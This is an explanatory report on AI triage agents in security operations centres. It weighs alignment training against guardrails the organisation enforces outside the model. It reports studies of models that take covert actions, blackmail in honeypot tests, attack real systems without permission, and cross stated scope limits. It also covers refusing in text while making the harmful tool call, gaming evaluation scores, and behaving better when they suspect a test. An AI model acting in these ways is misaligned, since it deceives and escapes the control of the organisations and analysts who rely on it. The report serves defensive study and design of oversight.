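# AI agents in security operations: what alignment training covers and what operational guardrails must add

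## Security agents, safety training and guardrails

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. In the last few years, SOCs have begun to hand part of this work to security agents, which are AI models that use tools in a loop to investigate or respond to security events. Some agents only read and summarise, while others can close an alert, cut a computer off from the network or lock an employee out of an account.

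The companies that build the models train them to follow instructions, be honest and decline harmful requests. That training happens before anyone knows where the model will be used, so it cannot include local rules, such as that one hospital's scheduling server must stay online or that only the night-shift lead may approve locking out an executive. Organisations therefore put further limits around the model, and when something goes wrong, it matters a good deal which limits come from training and which the organisation added.

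### From telemetry to containment

Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, divides the work of every SOC into five steps: collect data, detect threats in it, triage the alerts, investigate the ones that matter and respond to those that prove real.

The data is telemetry, meaning the logs, alerts and records that computers, networks and accounts produce. Much of it flows into a security information and event management system (SIEM), which stores logs from many sources in searchable form and raises an alert when a record matches a detection rule. Other alerts come from endpoint security, the protective software on individual laptops and servers, and some come from employees who report strange emails. Of the SOC staff surveyed in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% said endpoint security alerts trigger a response from their team, 78% named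 automated SIEM alerts and 77% named user reports.

Most alerts do not turn out to be incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An incident is an event that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or violates security policy or law, or is about to do so. Many alerts are what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that environment. Only someone who checks the local context can tell that the activity is legitimate.

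That check is triage, in which first-tier analysts look at each alert and either close it or escalate it to colleagues for deeper analysis. A wrong escalation wastes some of an analyst's time, but a wrong closure may mean that nobody looks at a real attack again. High alert volume makes both errors more likely. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. This backlog is the main argument for using agents in the SOC. It also means that an agent that misses some attacks should often be compared with having nobody open the alert at all.

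If the investigation finds a real intrusion, the team tries to contain it, which Nelson and colleagues use to mean preventing the incident from spreading. The team might, for example, move a compromised machine to an isolated network. The next step, eradication, removes what the attacker left behind or could still use. In the NIST guidance, this includes deleting malware and disabling breached accounts. Teams sometimes prefer to leave an intruder in place for a while and watch, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous and tell teams to discuss it with the legal department first. They also advise organisations to consider automating some containment and eradication, while still letting staff choose actions by hand. Automatic response is older than language models, but conventional automation acts when a fixed condition is met, whereas an agent chooses an action after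 reading the evidence.

### How an agent works in a SOC

A language model on its own takes a prompt and returns text. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model placed in a loop, in which the system observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before selecting the next action.

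When an agent executes an operation, the model and the application around it divide the work. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract between the two. The developer defines the available operations and their inputs, and the model chooses when to use one. The model can't carry out an operation itself. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format, other software acts on that request, and the model then receives the result as new input.

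For example, a triage agent at a company of a few thousand people might have four tools, which let it query logs, close an alert, isolate a computer and disable an account. At 2.14 one morning, an alert fires because a laptop in the payroll department has run an encoded command. Attackers run such commands, but so do the IT department's own installation scripts. The agent's software gives the model the alert and descriptions of the four tools. The model outputs a request for the laptop's logs from an hour before the alert to an hour after it. The software runs the search in the SIEM and adds the results to the model's input. They show that the command fetched a file from an unfamiliar address, and that the laptop's user then logged in to a file server she had never used before. The model then outputs a request to isolate the laptop. The software passes this to the product that manages the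 company's machines and returns a confirmation or an error to the model. The agent's trace is the full record of these messages, tool calls and results.

The four tools carry different risks. Querying logs changes nothing on the network, but it brings text into the model's input that an attacker may have written. Closing an alert seems minor because anyone can reopen it, but someone has to think to do so. Isolating a computer is immediately visible and reversible, but on the last working day of the month it may delay the payroll. Disabling an account locks its owner out of every machine, and if a backup program uses the account, the backups stop.

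Products roughly like this are already in use. Microsoft offers a triage agent in its Defender security suite that resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves incidents it classifies as real open for an analyst. The version for reported phishing emails is generally available, and the extension to cloud and identity alerts is in preview. Sophos, a security company, automates more. One of its security chiefs told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in its managed service, and that some protective steps, such as stopping a user from opening new sessions, can begin before the investigation ends. Among Crowley's respondents, 79% use some kind of AI or machine-learning tool, but only 36% have made such tools part of a defined SOC workflow.

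### How alignment training works

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Developers first set them by training the model to predict text from a very large collection. The resulting system will continue a phishing email about as readily as an incident report. Alignment training then adjusts the same weights to shape how the model tends to behave.

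The best-known method of safety training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Then they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. This changes how likely the model is to give certain answers, but doesn't add rules to it. If the raters preferred answers that decline to write ransomware, the model becomes more likely to decline requests like the ones in the training data, and may also become more likely to decline less similar ones.

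Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers also have a model do some of the comparing. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model first criticises and revises answers using a list of written principles. Later, a model uses the principles to pick the better of two answers, and those picks replace human ones. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains a model on worked examples in which the reasoning before the answer recalls the relevant part of a safety policy and applies it to the request. The trained model can then reason over the policy without having it in its prompt.

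Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. The provider's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. Text inside a tool's result, such as a log line, should carry no authority. The training examples contain conflicting instructions from these sources, and developers reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. This training is useful for an agent that reads logs, because an attacker can write an instruction into a log to try to make the agent follow it, which is known as prompt injection.

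Safety training leaves a set of tendencies in the model's weights. These tendencies stay with the model in every deployment and can cover situations that nobody listed in advance, which a permission table cannot do. But a deployer cannot tell from the weights whether the agent will isolate a payroll laptop, and can only test how often it does.

### Three places for a limit

A limit on the triage agent can sit in the model's weights, in the provider's service or in the deployer's own system.

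When a limit is in the model's weights, the model itself refuses the request. A provider safeguard is a filter or classifier that the provider runs around the model, and it can block a request regardless of how the model would have answered. Operational guardrails are limits that the deploying organisation enforces outside the model on what the agent may read, do or report as finished. *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), lists typical guardrails: a strict list of allowed tools, access controls on every tool call, mandatory human approval for high-impact actions, and a layer that checks each proposed action deterministically before it runs, so that the same action under the same policy always gets the same result.

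*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype triage agent whose surrounding software restricts it to read-only actions and logs every decision. The agent correctly classified all six of its synthetic test alerts. Six alerts are far too few to establish its accuracy, but the software prevents the agent from isolating anything, whatever the model outputs.

Suppose the payroll laptop is still online at eight in the morning. The analyst who comes on shift at first sees only that the agent did not isolate it, but can usually tell from the trace which of three different things happened.

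The agent's transcript may contain a reply in which the model declines to continue, perhaps because the logs it was given included the attacker's script and the task had come to resemble a request for help with malware. The reply contains no tool request, so the software had nothing to run, and giving the agent more permissions would not help. The company can explain the defensive purpose more clearly in the prompt, try another model or report the case to the provider, whose next model version may behave differently.

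An agent's trace may also stop early because the provider's classifier flagged the script and the service returned an error or a notice that it had blocked the exchange. The model itself might have complied, so rewording the prompt to justify the request doesn't address the cause. The lasting remedy is an arrangement with the provider, if the provider offers one to defenders.

In the last case, the trace shows a well-formed request to isolate the laptop, followed by an error from the company's own systems. Perhaps the agent's account lacks the permission, or payroll machines are on a list that requires a person's approval. Only the company can change this outcome, and it may well decide to change only who receives the approval request at 2.14 in the morning. If a team blames the error on an overcautious model and swaps in a more compliant one, it will get the same error again, along with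 weaker refusals everywhere else.

Instructions in an agent's prompt depend on the model's training to work, even though the deployer writes them. If the prompt says "never isolate a payroll machine without approval" and the model overlooks this in a long investigation, or text in a log leads the model to disregard it, no other component stops the request. When assessing what protection remains if the model errs, prompt instructions should therefore be grouped with the model's training rather than with operational guardrails.

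The other complication is that the deployer may not run the software that executes the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the deployer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. The deployer's code can inspect a client call before running it, but a server tool has already run by the time its result arrives, so any check beforehand has to come from the provider. CIS adds more broadly that whoever owns the runtime controls the agent's memory, logs and tool interfaces.

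A deployer can still control an agent's permissions when someone else runs it. For Microsoft's triage agent, the customer assigns an identity and a role. The permissions Microsoft lists as necessary let the agent read security data and manage alerts, but not isolate machines or disable accounts. The customer may instead connect an existing user account, in which case the agent inherits whatever that account can do. The possible damage therefore depends on the customer's choice, even though the model and the provider's service stay the same. Researchers have given less attention to limiting agents' permissions than to making agents capable. After reviewing 100 peer-reviewed papers, Nie and colleagues concluded that researchers have produced agents that can act, but that firm limits on what those agents may do and ways to audit what they did are still missing.

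An agent can also fail by taking an ordinary, permitted action at the wrong moment, which is harder for a SOC to notice than a blocked action. Tsegai and colleagues gave agents 1,247 alerts to triage, 225 of them from a recorded attack, and let them search a live SIEM for evidence. They tested five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each wrongly dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Training a model to avoid harm is unlikely to stop it from closing an alert, and a classifier that looks for malicious requests would find none.

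The same team then built a different structure around the same model. Separate agents gather evidence, challenge the proposed verdict and judge between the two, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. The share of missed attacks fell to 3.1%. The agents sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, up from 8.5–14.0%, and these figures imply that nearly all of those were real attacks. However, the researchers designed the new structure after studying failures on these same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, so a current model might miss fewer attacks without the new structure. The judge is also a model and can make mistakes. Still, the model's weights did not change between the two results, so the improvement came from what the surrounding system required before closing an alert.

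Declining to write ransomware and leaving the payroll laptop alone until someone approves are both safe behaviour for the triage agent, but they rest on different knowledge and can fail in different places. This raises the question of which of the agent's duties training can secure and which need a check somewhere else.

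## What alignment training gives an agent that does security work

A company can use a permission table to decide in advance whether the triage agent's account may call a given tool on a given machine. But the table only applies when the agent requests a call. The agent must first interpret its instructions, sometimes in situations no rule covers, and afterwards it must tell an analyst what it did. A list of allowed calls can't cover these duties, so they depend on the model, and alignment training is the main way developers improve how it performs them.

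Several groups have measured how much such training helps, and some of the improvements are large. But none of the main studies was designed to measure SOC work, so a company that relies on these results for its triage agent is extrapolating.

### Unclear instructions

A model trained on many human judgements about good answers will usually look through the rest of the conversation for the most likely meaning of an ambiguous instruction, and it can ask when two readings would have very different consequences. Suppose the night-shift lead sees an alert about a payroll laptop and types "sort this out before people get in". She may want the agent to isolate the laptop, and perhaps disable the user's account too, or she may only want a write-up by eight. The agent's permissions could allow all of these, in which case they don't help it choose.

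In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sha, Tian and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained two small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to ask for confirmation before taking risky actions. They had a larger model write 20,000 benign, malicious and sensitive user requests. A sensitive request is innocent in itself but calls for a risky action. The small models then practised with simulated tools. They earned a reward for calling the tool at once on a benign request and for refusing a malicious one. On a sensitive request, a model had to ask for confirmation. The simulator answered yes or no at random, and the model earned the reward only if it followed the answer.

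Both models scored 0 out of 100 on the team's own test of sensitive requests before training. After training against threats from users and from tools, the smaller model scored 97.3 and the larger one 86.2. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit. The test gives credit for a confirmation request in a special format, which the untrained models may never have learned, and the larger model generated both the training requests and the test. Scores rose less on a public benchmark of risky requests, from 15.3 to 50.1 for the smaller model and from 31.9 to 43.5 for the larger.

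The tests contained no SOC work, but one published example comes close. A user who introduces himself as the system administrator asks the agent to remove some temporary files, and the trained model asks for approval because deletion is irreversible. A SOC would want the agent to ask before isolating a payroll machine. Asking before deleting temporary files is probably a nuisance, and an agent that asks about most of several thousand alerts a day saves little time. The training did not teach the model which machines a particular company considers important enough to call someone about at night. The model also cannot verify that the user is the administrator, and *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training on behaviour alone cannot make actions safe while intent and authority are missing from the model's input.

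### Cases the policy never mentioned

Suppose the company's playbook requires the agent to isolate any computer that downloads a file from an unfamiliar address and then contacts other machines. Whoever wrote the rule had laptops in mind, but one night the computer that triggers it controls the electronic locks on a warehouse where people are working. Conventional automation would isolate the computer. A model with some general sense of why isolation is useful, and of what might happen when the doors stop responding, might stop and call a person.

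*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that training can improve this kind of judgement. It used honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical shortcut to it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up a very similar shortcut lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% with the best version of the transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethics and values as well. Since the assistant behaved correctly in both sets, the added discussion probably made the difference.

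The team then wrote conversations less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, with no tools and no temptation of its own. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts.

This is encouraging for the warehouse case, because no developer is likely to train a model on warehouse locks, so the agent will have to rely on reasons it learned elsewhere. But the honeypots contained no security work, and they were stark moral dilemmas whose right answer most people would see quickly. Deciding whether an odd login justifies waking the payroll manager depends mostly on local facts, which training on ethical reasoning does not supply. Even in the warehouse, the agent can stop only if the telemetry or the company's equipment list shows what the computer controls.

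### Honest reports

Suppose the agent's log query for the payroll laptop times out, so the agent never sees half an hour of activity. The analyst on the next shift needs to know about the gap. An agent could leave it out and write that it found no further activity, which would be literally true. The company can require certain fields in the handover note, but it can't list in advance everything an agent might omit.

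In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an attempt to train this kind of candour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, is about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Scheming is hard to observe, so the researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 on a short specification that forbids covert actions and deception. They then tested the model on 26 evaluations, comprising more than 180 environments, that differed a good deal from the training examples. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

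The evaluations tested for concealment in general, so the 0.4% does not measure how often a triage agent would hide a gap in its logs. But an agent that closed an alert against instructions and left this out of its note would be taking a covert action in the study's sense, which is the kind of behaviour the training is meant to reduce.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project that used AI agents to search for training methods. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and tried them on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion weights, with about half an hour of training per attempt. Some of the failures are directly relevant to a handover note, such as stating something the model knows to be false or answering confidently instead of admitting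 ignorance. A separate program scored each attempt on three to five public benchmarks for the relevant failure, and the researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents.

According to Anthropic's summary of the project, training closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score across the ten failures. For deception, it closed 85%. For every failure, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The agents' best methods outscored proposals from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try many times. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data that closed 65% of the gap for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

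None of the ten sets of tests covered security operations. Chen and colleagues found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rescoring the same model to get a better result by chance. A SOC would want to know whether a triage agent does something similar, such as repeating a search with slightly different terms until it comes back empty.

An honest agent can still be wrong. When the GPT-4.1 agents in the study by Tsegai and colleagues dismissed real attacks, they had misjudged the evidence and were probably not hiding anything. Even if an agent accurately reports how it reached a wrong decision, the alert stays closed.

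### Plainly malicious orders

An administrator who is about to lose his job might ask the agent to close every alert from his laptop and lock out the colleague investigating him. The agent is allowed to close alerts and disable accounts, so both requests could pass a permission check. If the model declines because his purpose is obvious, the company has some protection that its permission table doesn't provide.

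Developers can train agents to refuse malicious requests fairly well. On the malicious requests that Sha and colleagues generated, training raised the smaller model's score from 0.9 to 99.9 and the larger model's from 5.6 to 99.2. In one example, a user tells the agent to extract all of a company's cloud credentials and email them to him, and the trained model refuses.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a small judge model that reads an agent's whole trace and labels it safe or unsafe. The laboratory generated 32,787 pairs of examples in which an agent encounters a harmful request or a planted instruction, and used the judge to select 28,705 in which the agent handled it safely. It mixed these with 50,000 ordinary tool-use examples to train Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning,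 using the judge to score safety and simple simulators to score task completion. On AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate rose from 28% to 77%.

That still leaves almost a quarter of the harmful tasks, and the judge may be part of the reason. Its standard 4-billion-parameter version labelled 72.4% of 1,000 traces correctly in the laboratory's own test, about as accurate as GPT-5.4, a much more expensive model. A model that learns from the judge will also learn some of its mistakes. None of these tests involved an agent triaging alerts.

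The laboratory also tried the judge as a check on a working agent. The judge reads the trace just before the agent sends its final reply, and the software can then block the reply. In 260 attempts to make an agent reveal its hidden instructions and similar information, the share of unsafe replies fell from 42% to 27%. Blocking the reply would not reconnect the payroll laptop if the triage agent had already isolated it. *AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges this limit and recommends adding permission rules, checks when the agent calls a tool, and human approval for high-risk actions.

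### What the training costs

The training that produced these gains sometimes made the models worse at ordinary work. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model picks the right tool and fills in its inputs correctly, the larger of Sha and colleagues' models fell from 95.5 to 67.3 after training, while the smaller one lost four points. Sha and colleagues conclude that their training preserves the models' usefulness, and the larger model did improve from 75.0 to 94.6 on a test they built. But a triage agent that gets a third of its tool calls wrong would be very hard to use.

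In *AgentDoG 1.5*, the trained model completed 53% of harmless tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tool use, down from 77% before training. Much of the drop apparently came from retraining a small model on ordinary tool-use examples, because training the same model on those examples alone lowered the figure even further, to 36%. On a different benchmark, AgentDyn, the safety examples did seem to hurt. Ordinary examples lowered the completion rate from 49% to 25%, and adding the safety examples lowered it to 6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 23%.

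Such losses may be avoidable. *ToolHazard* (2026) describes models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that improved on harmless tasks while learning to resist attacks hidden in tool results. During training, a model that took no action failed its task, so it could not earn full reward by refusing everything.

In the study of automated researchers, all ten reported methods lowered scores for following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues had a check meant to reject methods that damage capabilities, but with 200 test prompts it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In a SOC, such a loss might mean that an agent searches one hour of logs when an analyst asks for two.

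Most of these results come from small models, and the large commercial ones may lose less. SOC agents also have a small advantage because their log queries and isolation requests usually go through structured tools, which have fixed names and explicit inputs. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) observes that research on training agents to be both safe and useful has mostly dealt with tools of this kind. The research is less useful to anyone building an agent that operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

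### From a test rate to a year of alerts

Training only makes bad outputs less likely, so an agent can still go wrong on its next run. A reported failure rate of 0.4% is the share of failures in a finite set of test runs.

If o3's 0.4% rate carried over to a triage agent that takes 50,000 actions a year, or about 137 a day, the agent would take an expected 50,000 × 0.004 = 200 covert actions a year. At the 13% rate before training, it would take 6,500, so the training would be well worth having. But if each action carried the same independent risk, the agent would be more likely than not to take at least one covert action within its first 173 actions, or little more than a day. An analyst who relied on the agent's notes would miss most of the 200, since the agent would have concealed them.

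The real number could be much higher or lower than 200. It could be much lower because researchers design evaluations of this type to make concealment tempting, whereas most of a triage agent's actions are log queries that give it nothing to hide. The percentage is also per test run, and a single run can contain many actions.

However, models often recognise that they are being tested. Schoen and colleagues found models mentioning this in their written reasoning, and showed experimentally that models took covert actions less often when they had this awareness than when they did not. They therefore could not rule out that part of the fall to 0.4% occurred because the model suspected a test. An agent that handles hundreds of near-identical alerts a week may have less reason to suspect one.

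A test also becomes less informative when developers have trained on something like it. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, reached a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the honeypots. After Anthropic had largely fixed the behavior seen in the original blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for other failures in models from several companies and found some, including secret changes to code (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

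The closest evidence from security work comes from four incidents, investigated by Anthropic, in which its models attacked real systems without permission during hacking exercises. The models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced this kind of biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated rerun of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate for two newer models was lower but still high, at roughly 30%. Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests had pointed to misbehaviour this serious.

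Failures would probably also come in clusters rather than evenly over the year. If an installation script sets off the same alert on 300 laptops and the model misjudges it on one, it will probably misjudge it on most of the others. An attacker who finds a trick that works on the agent can use it again. Developers also train models to resist instructions planted in logs, but the attacker only has to find a trick that the training missed.

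A company can test an agent on its own alerts, but the number of tests required soon becomes impractical. Zero failures in 20 runs, the number Lynch and colleagues used per model in each scenario, is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. By a common rule of thumb, n clean tests put the rate below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that an agent fails less than once in 50,000 actions, a company would need about 150,000 clean tests, all resembling its real work. Many duties don't require such a low failure rate. An analyst can probably accept one summary in 250 that leaves out something minor. But if the agent must never isolate a payroll machine on the last working day of the month, removing its permission to do so is much easier than testing.

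## Harmful text and harmful action

A company knows which machines run payroll and when they matter, so it can remove the triage agent's permission to isolate them. The command to isolate a machine doesn't include either fact. Researchers therefore distinguish content safety, where the harm lies in what a model writes, from action safety, where the harm lies in how an action relates to what somebody authorised.

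Working ransomware code is a matter of content safety. A reader can recognise the harm in the code itself, and the model can avoid contributing to it by declining to write the code. But the triage agent might output a request to disable the account of an employee called Ortiz, and the request would read the same whether or not anyone had authorised it. If the night-shift lead ordered it because someone had stolen the password, the request is routine. If nobody ordered it, or an attacker planted the order in a log, the agent is locking Ortiz out without authority.

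Telling these cases apart takes two facts from outside the request. One is the grant, the actions and resources that a responsible person has authorised for a task. The other is the instruction's provenance, the record of where it came from. A grant is often narrower than the agent's technical permissions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) observes that agents on shared infrastructure can routinely do more than anyone has delegated to them. For example, the triage agent may be able to disable any account in the company, even though tonight's task concerns only Ortiz.

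The distinction is less clear in security work than the ransomware example suggests. A phishing email written for a staff exercise may be identical to a criminal's, so the harm of a text can also depend on who wants it and why.

### Refusing in writing and acting anyway

When a chatbot answers a harmful request with "I can't help with that," it withholds the harmful text, but an agent can write the same sentence and still make the harmful tool call.

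*Mind the GAP* (2026) describes tests of six leading models on harmful requests in areas such as finance, law and infrastructure. All six sometimes refused in text while their tool calls carried out the forbidden action. Even with system prompts that stressed safety, this happened 219 times. Rules outside the model reduced information leaks but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

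In a separate test with 2,304 prompts, *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, a model made unsafe tool calls for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. The internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing actions in four of the five models examined, but restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in most of them.

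Training on written refusals sometimes carries over to tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports three combinations of model and training method that showed some transfer while the models still made 95–99% of ordinary calls. In other cases, the same approach reduced one model's rate of ordinary calls to 81% and caused two others to stop calling tools for ordinary requests. These pilot results came from a single random seed, so they may not be stable.

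The requests in these tests were plainly harmful, so the models had enough information to decline. More training on tool calls might fix many of these failures. The problem is harder when nothing the model reads shows that an action is harmful.

### The argument from missing authority

Li and Zhao, in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers have taken a method that works for chatbots and applied it to agents, where it cannot work. Their argument has five steps:

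1. The harm of a text depends on the text alone, so a model can learn to recognise it from labelled examples and prevent it by not writing it.
2. The harm of an action depends on whether it uses more authority than the grant allows, and on whether the instruction behind it reflects what the user wants or came from an untrusted source.
3. Neither the grant nor the provenance appears in the text of the action, so nobody can judge the action from that text alone.
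4. Neither of them appears in the model's input either.
5. Training can only teach a model to respond to what is in its input.

They conclude that training cannot put action safety into a model's weights, and that a component outside the model must enforce it.

To make the goal precise, they score a response a on three coordinates. The user's true intent is i and the grant is A.

- Competence: C(a) = 1 if a accomplishes i, and 0 otherwise.
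- Restraint: R(a) = 1 if auth(a) ⊆ A, and 0 otherwise.
- Resistance: B(a) = 1 if adv(a) is false, and 0 otherwise.

Here, auth(a) is the authority the action uses, and ⊆ means all of that authority falls within the grant. The condition adv(a) is true when the response obeys a malicious request or a planted instruction. Li and Zhao call a response action-aligned when it passes on every coordinate, which they write as S\*(a) = C(a) ∧ R(a) ∧ B(a).

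They compare this with the usual way of scoring agents, which rewards refusing malicious requests and complying with benign ones. Let ref(a) be 1 if the agent refuses and 0 if it complies, and let y be the benchmark's label for the request. Then:

S(a) = 1 if ref(a) = 1 and y = malicious, or if ref(a) = 0 and y = benign; otherwise S(a) = 0.

Suppose the lead asks two agents to disable Ortiz's account. One disables only that account, while the other disables every account in the payroll department, including Ortiz's. Both complied with a benign request, so ref(a) = 0 and y = benign for both, and both score 1. But R is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. The score depends only on ref(a) and y, and any formula that uses only these values gives both agents the same score.

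Li and Zhao add that the score uses a single bit, ref(a), to measure both competence and resistance. An agent that refuses more often therefore scores as more resistant and less competent, which they believe creates a false trade-off between safety and usefulness. The scoring probably does create part of the trade-off, but the drop in tool-calling accuracy in one of Sha and colleagues' models was a real loss regardless of how refusals are scored.

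The proof is correct, but it concerns a way of scoring agents and does not establish what a model can learn. A developer who can compute R during training can reward it. Some training methods already assess more than refusal. *Beyond Task Completion* describes one such method, RUBAS, which rates an agent's whole trace on tool use, tool inputs, responses and helpfulness.

### Writing the grant into the prompt

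The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the model never receives the grant. The text of an action does not contain the grant, but the company could write in the prompt that the agent may isolate laptops, that it needs the lead's approval for payroll machines, and that tonight it may disable only Ortiz's account. The model could then compare each planned action with the grant.

Models do seem to use such statements. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 76 harmless tasks such as tidying a directory. Each task had two versions, identical except that one prompt included a statement of what the user consented to. Depending on the underlying model, the agent overstepped in 0–3.9% of runs with the statement and 15.8–21.1% without it. However, the researchers had picked these tasks by hand. When they tested one of the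 models on a wider variety of tasks, the difference shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

Permissions granted in the prompt also need to be exact. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a list of exactly the tools each request needed, and the models made few unnecessary calls without completing less of the task. When the list included extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. Writing an exact list requires knowing the right tools in advance, but in an investigation the agent often learns which logs it needs only after reading the first ones.

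Even a precise grant of authority can fail when it is written in the prompt, because someone can forge it and the model can misread or ignore it. An attacker might falsely claim in a log entry that the lead has approved isolating all payroll machines. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, includes attacks that mislead the agent about its authority.

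An agent can misread an instruction even when no attacker is involved. For example, an agent told to avoid disrupting payroll must decide whether this covers a printer in the payroll office, and people may not agree on the answer either. Zhang and colleagues distinguish what a request literally entails, what the user would want and what the organisation's policy permits. When people reviewed 340 calls that went beyond the literal request, they considered 71% unwanted and 12% welcome. Anyone applying Li and Zhao's formula must choose which of these scopes the set A represents.

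*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models ignore clear limits. It ran eight models through 30 simulated website security tests. In one, the agent had to find out whether an ordinary helpdesk account could read a code in a restricted ticket. The instructions told it not to change who owned a ticket, but changing the owner was the only way to reach the code. In the other tests, too, an agent could finish only by disobeying its instructions.

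With no limits in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of the runs. With limits, it completed 9.4%, which suggests that it understood them and usually obeyed them. It still crossed a limit in an estimated 30% of runs, or about 23% after correcting for false alarms by the AI judge that read the traces. Across the eight models, the uncorrected estimates ranged from 13% to 66%. Writing the limits as formal rules of engagement did not consistently help.

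These rates are probably higher than a SOC would see, since most investigations offer some permitted way forward. A SOC would still worry about the 46 runs in which the agent obtained the code by a forbidden route and then did not submit it. In some of those traces, the agent had realised it was out of scope and started looking for another way. If a triage agent realises this only after isolating a machine, it has already disconnected that machine from the network.

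### Impossible or unreliable

Li and Zhao are right that training cannot supply the grant when it is missing from the input. Suppose that in seven out of ten cases that look like Ortiz's, the lead has approved disabling the account, and in three she has not. If nothing in the model's input distinguishes these cases, a model that always acts will be wrong 30% of the time, and one that never acts 70%. No training can bring the error rate below 30% as long as the model has to choose between acting and not acting. The model can do better by asking the lead, because her answer adds the missing fact to its input. Developers can train models to ask, as Sha and colleagues did.

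This reasoning does not apply when the grant is in the prompt. What matters then is how reliably the model follows the grant. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* says in its abstract that action safety "cannot be installed in weights", but in the heading of its second claim it says only that such behaviour is hard to learn. The evidence supports the weaker statement.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, tried to directly train a model with 4 billion weights to follow least privilege, the rule that an actor should hold and use only the authority its task needs. They specified how much authority was sufficient for each of 1,500 invented tasks and reduced the model's reward when it used more. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The model also completed far more tasks safely, so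 it had not simply learned to do nothing.

The improvement carried over poorly to other tests. On one outside benchmark, the rate of excess authority fell only from 43.3% to 40.7%, and on another it stayed at about 45%. After 400 more training tasks, half of them modelled on the second benchmark, the rate on that benchmark fell to 38%, and to 27% with an explicit instruction to use the least authority. The researchers had also picked the best of three training runs. They recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can affect.

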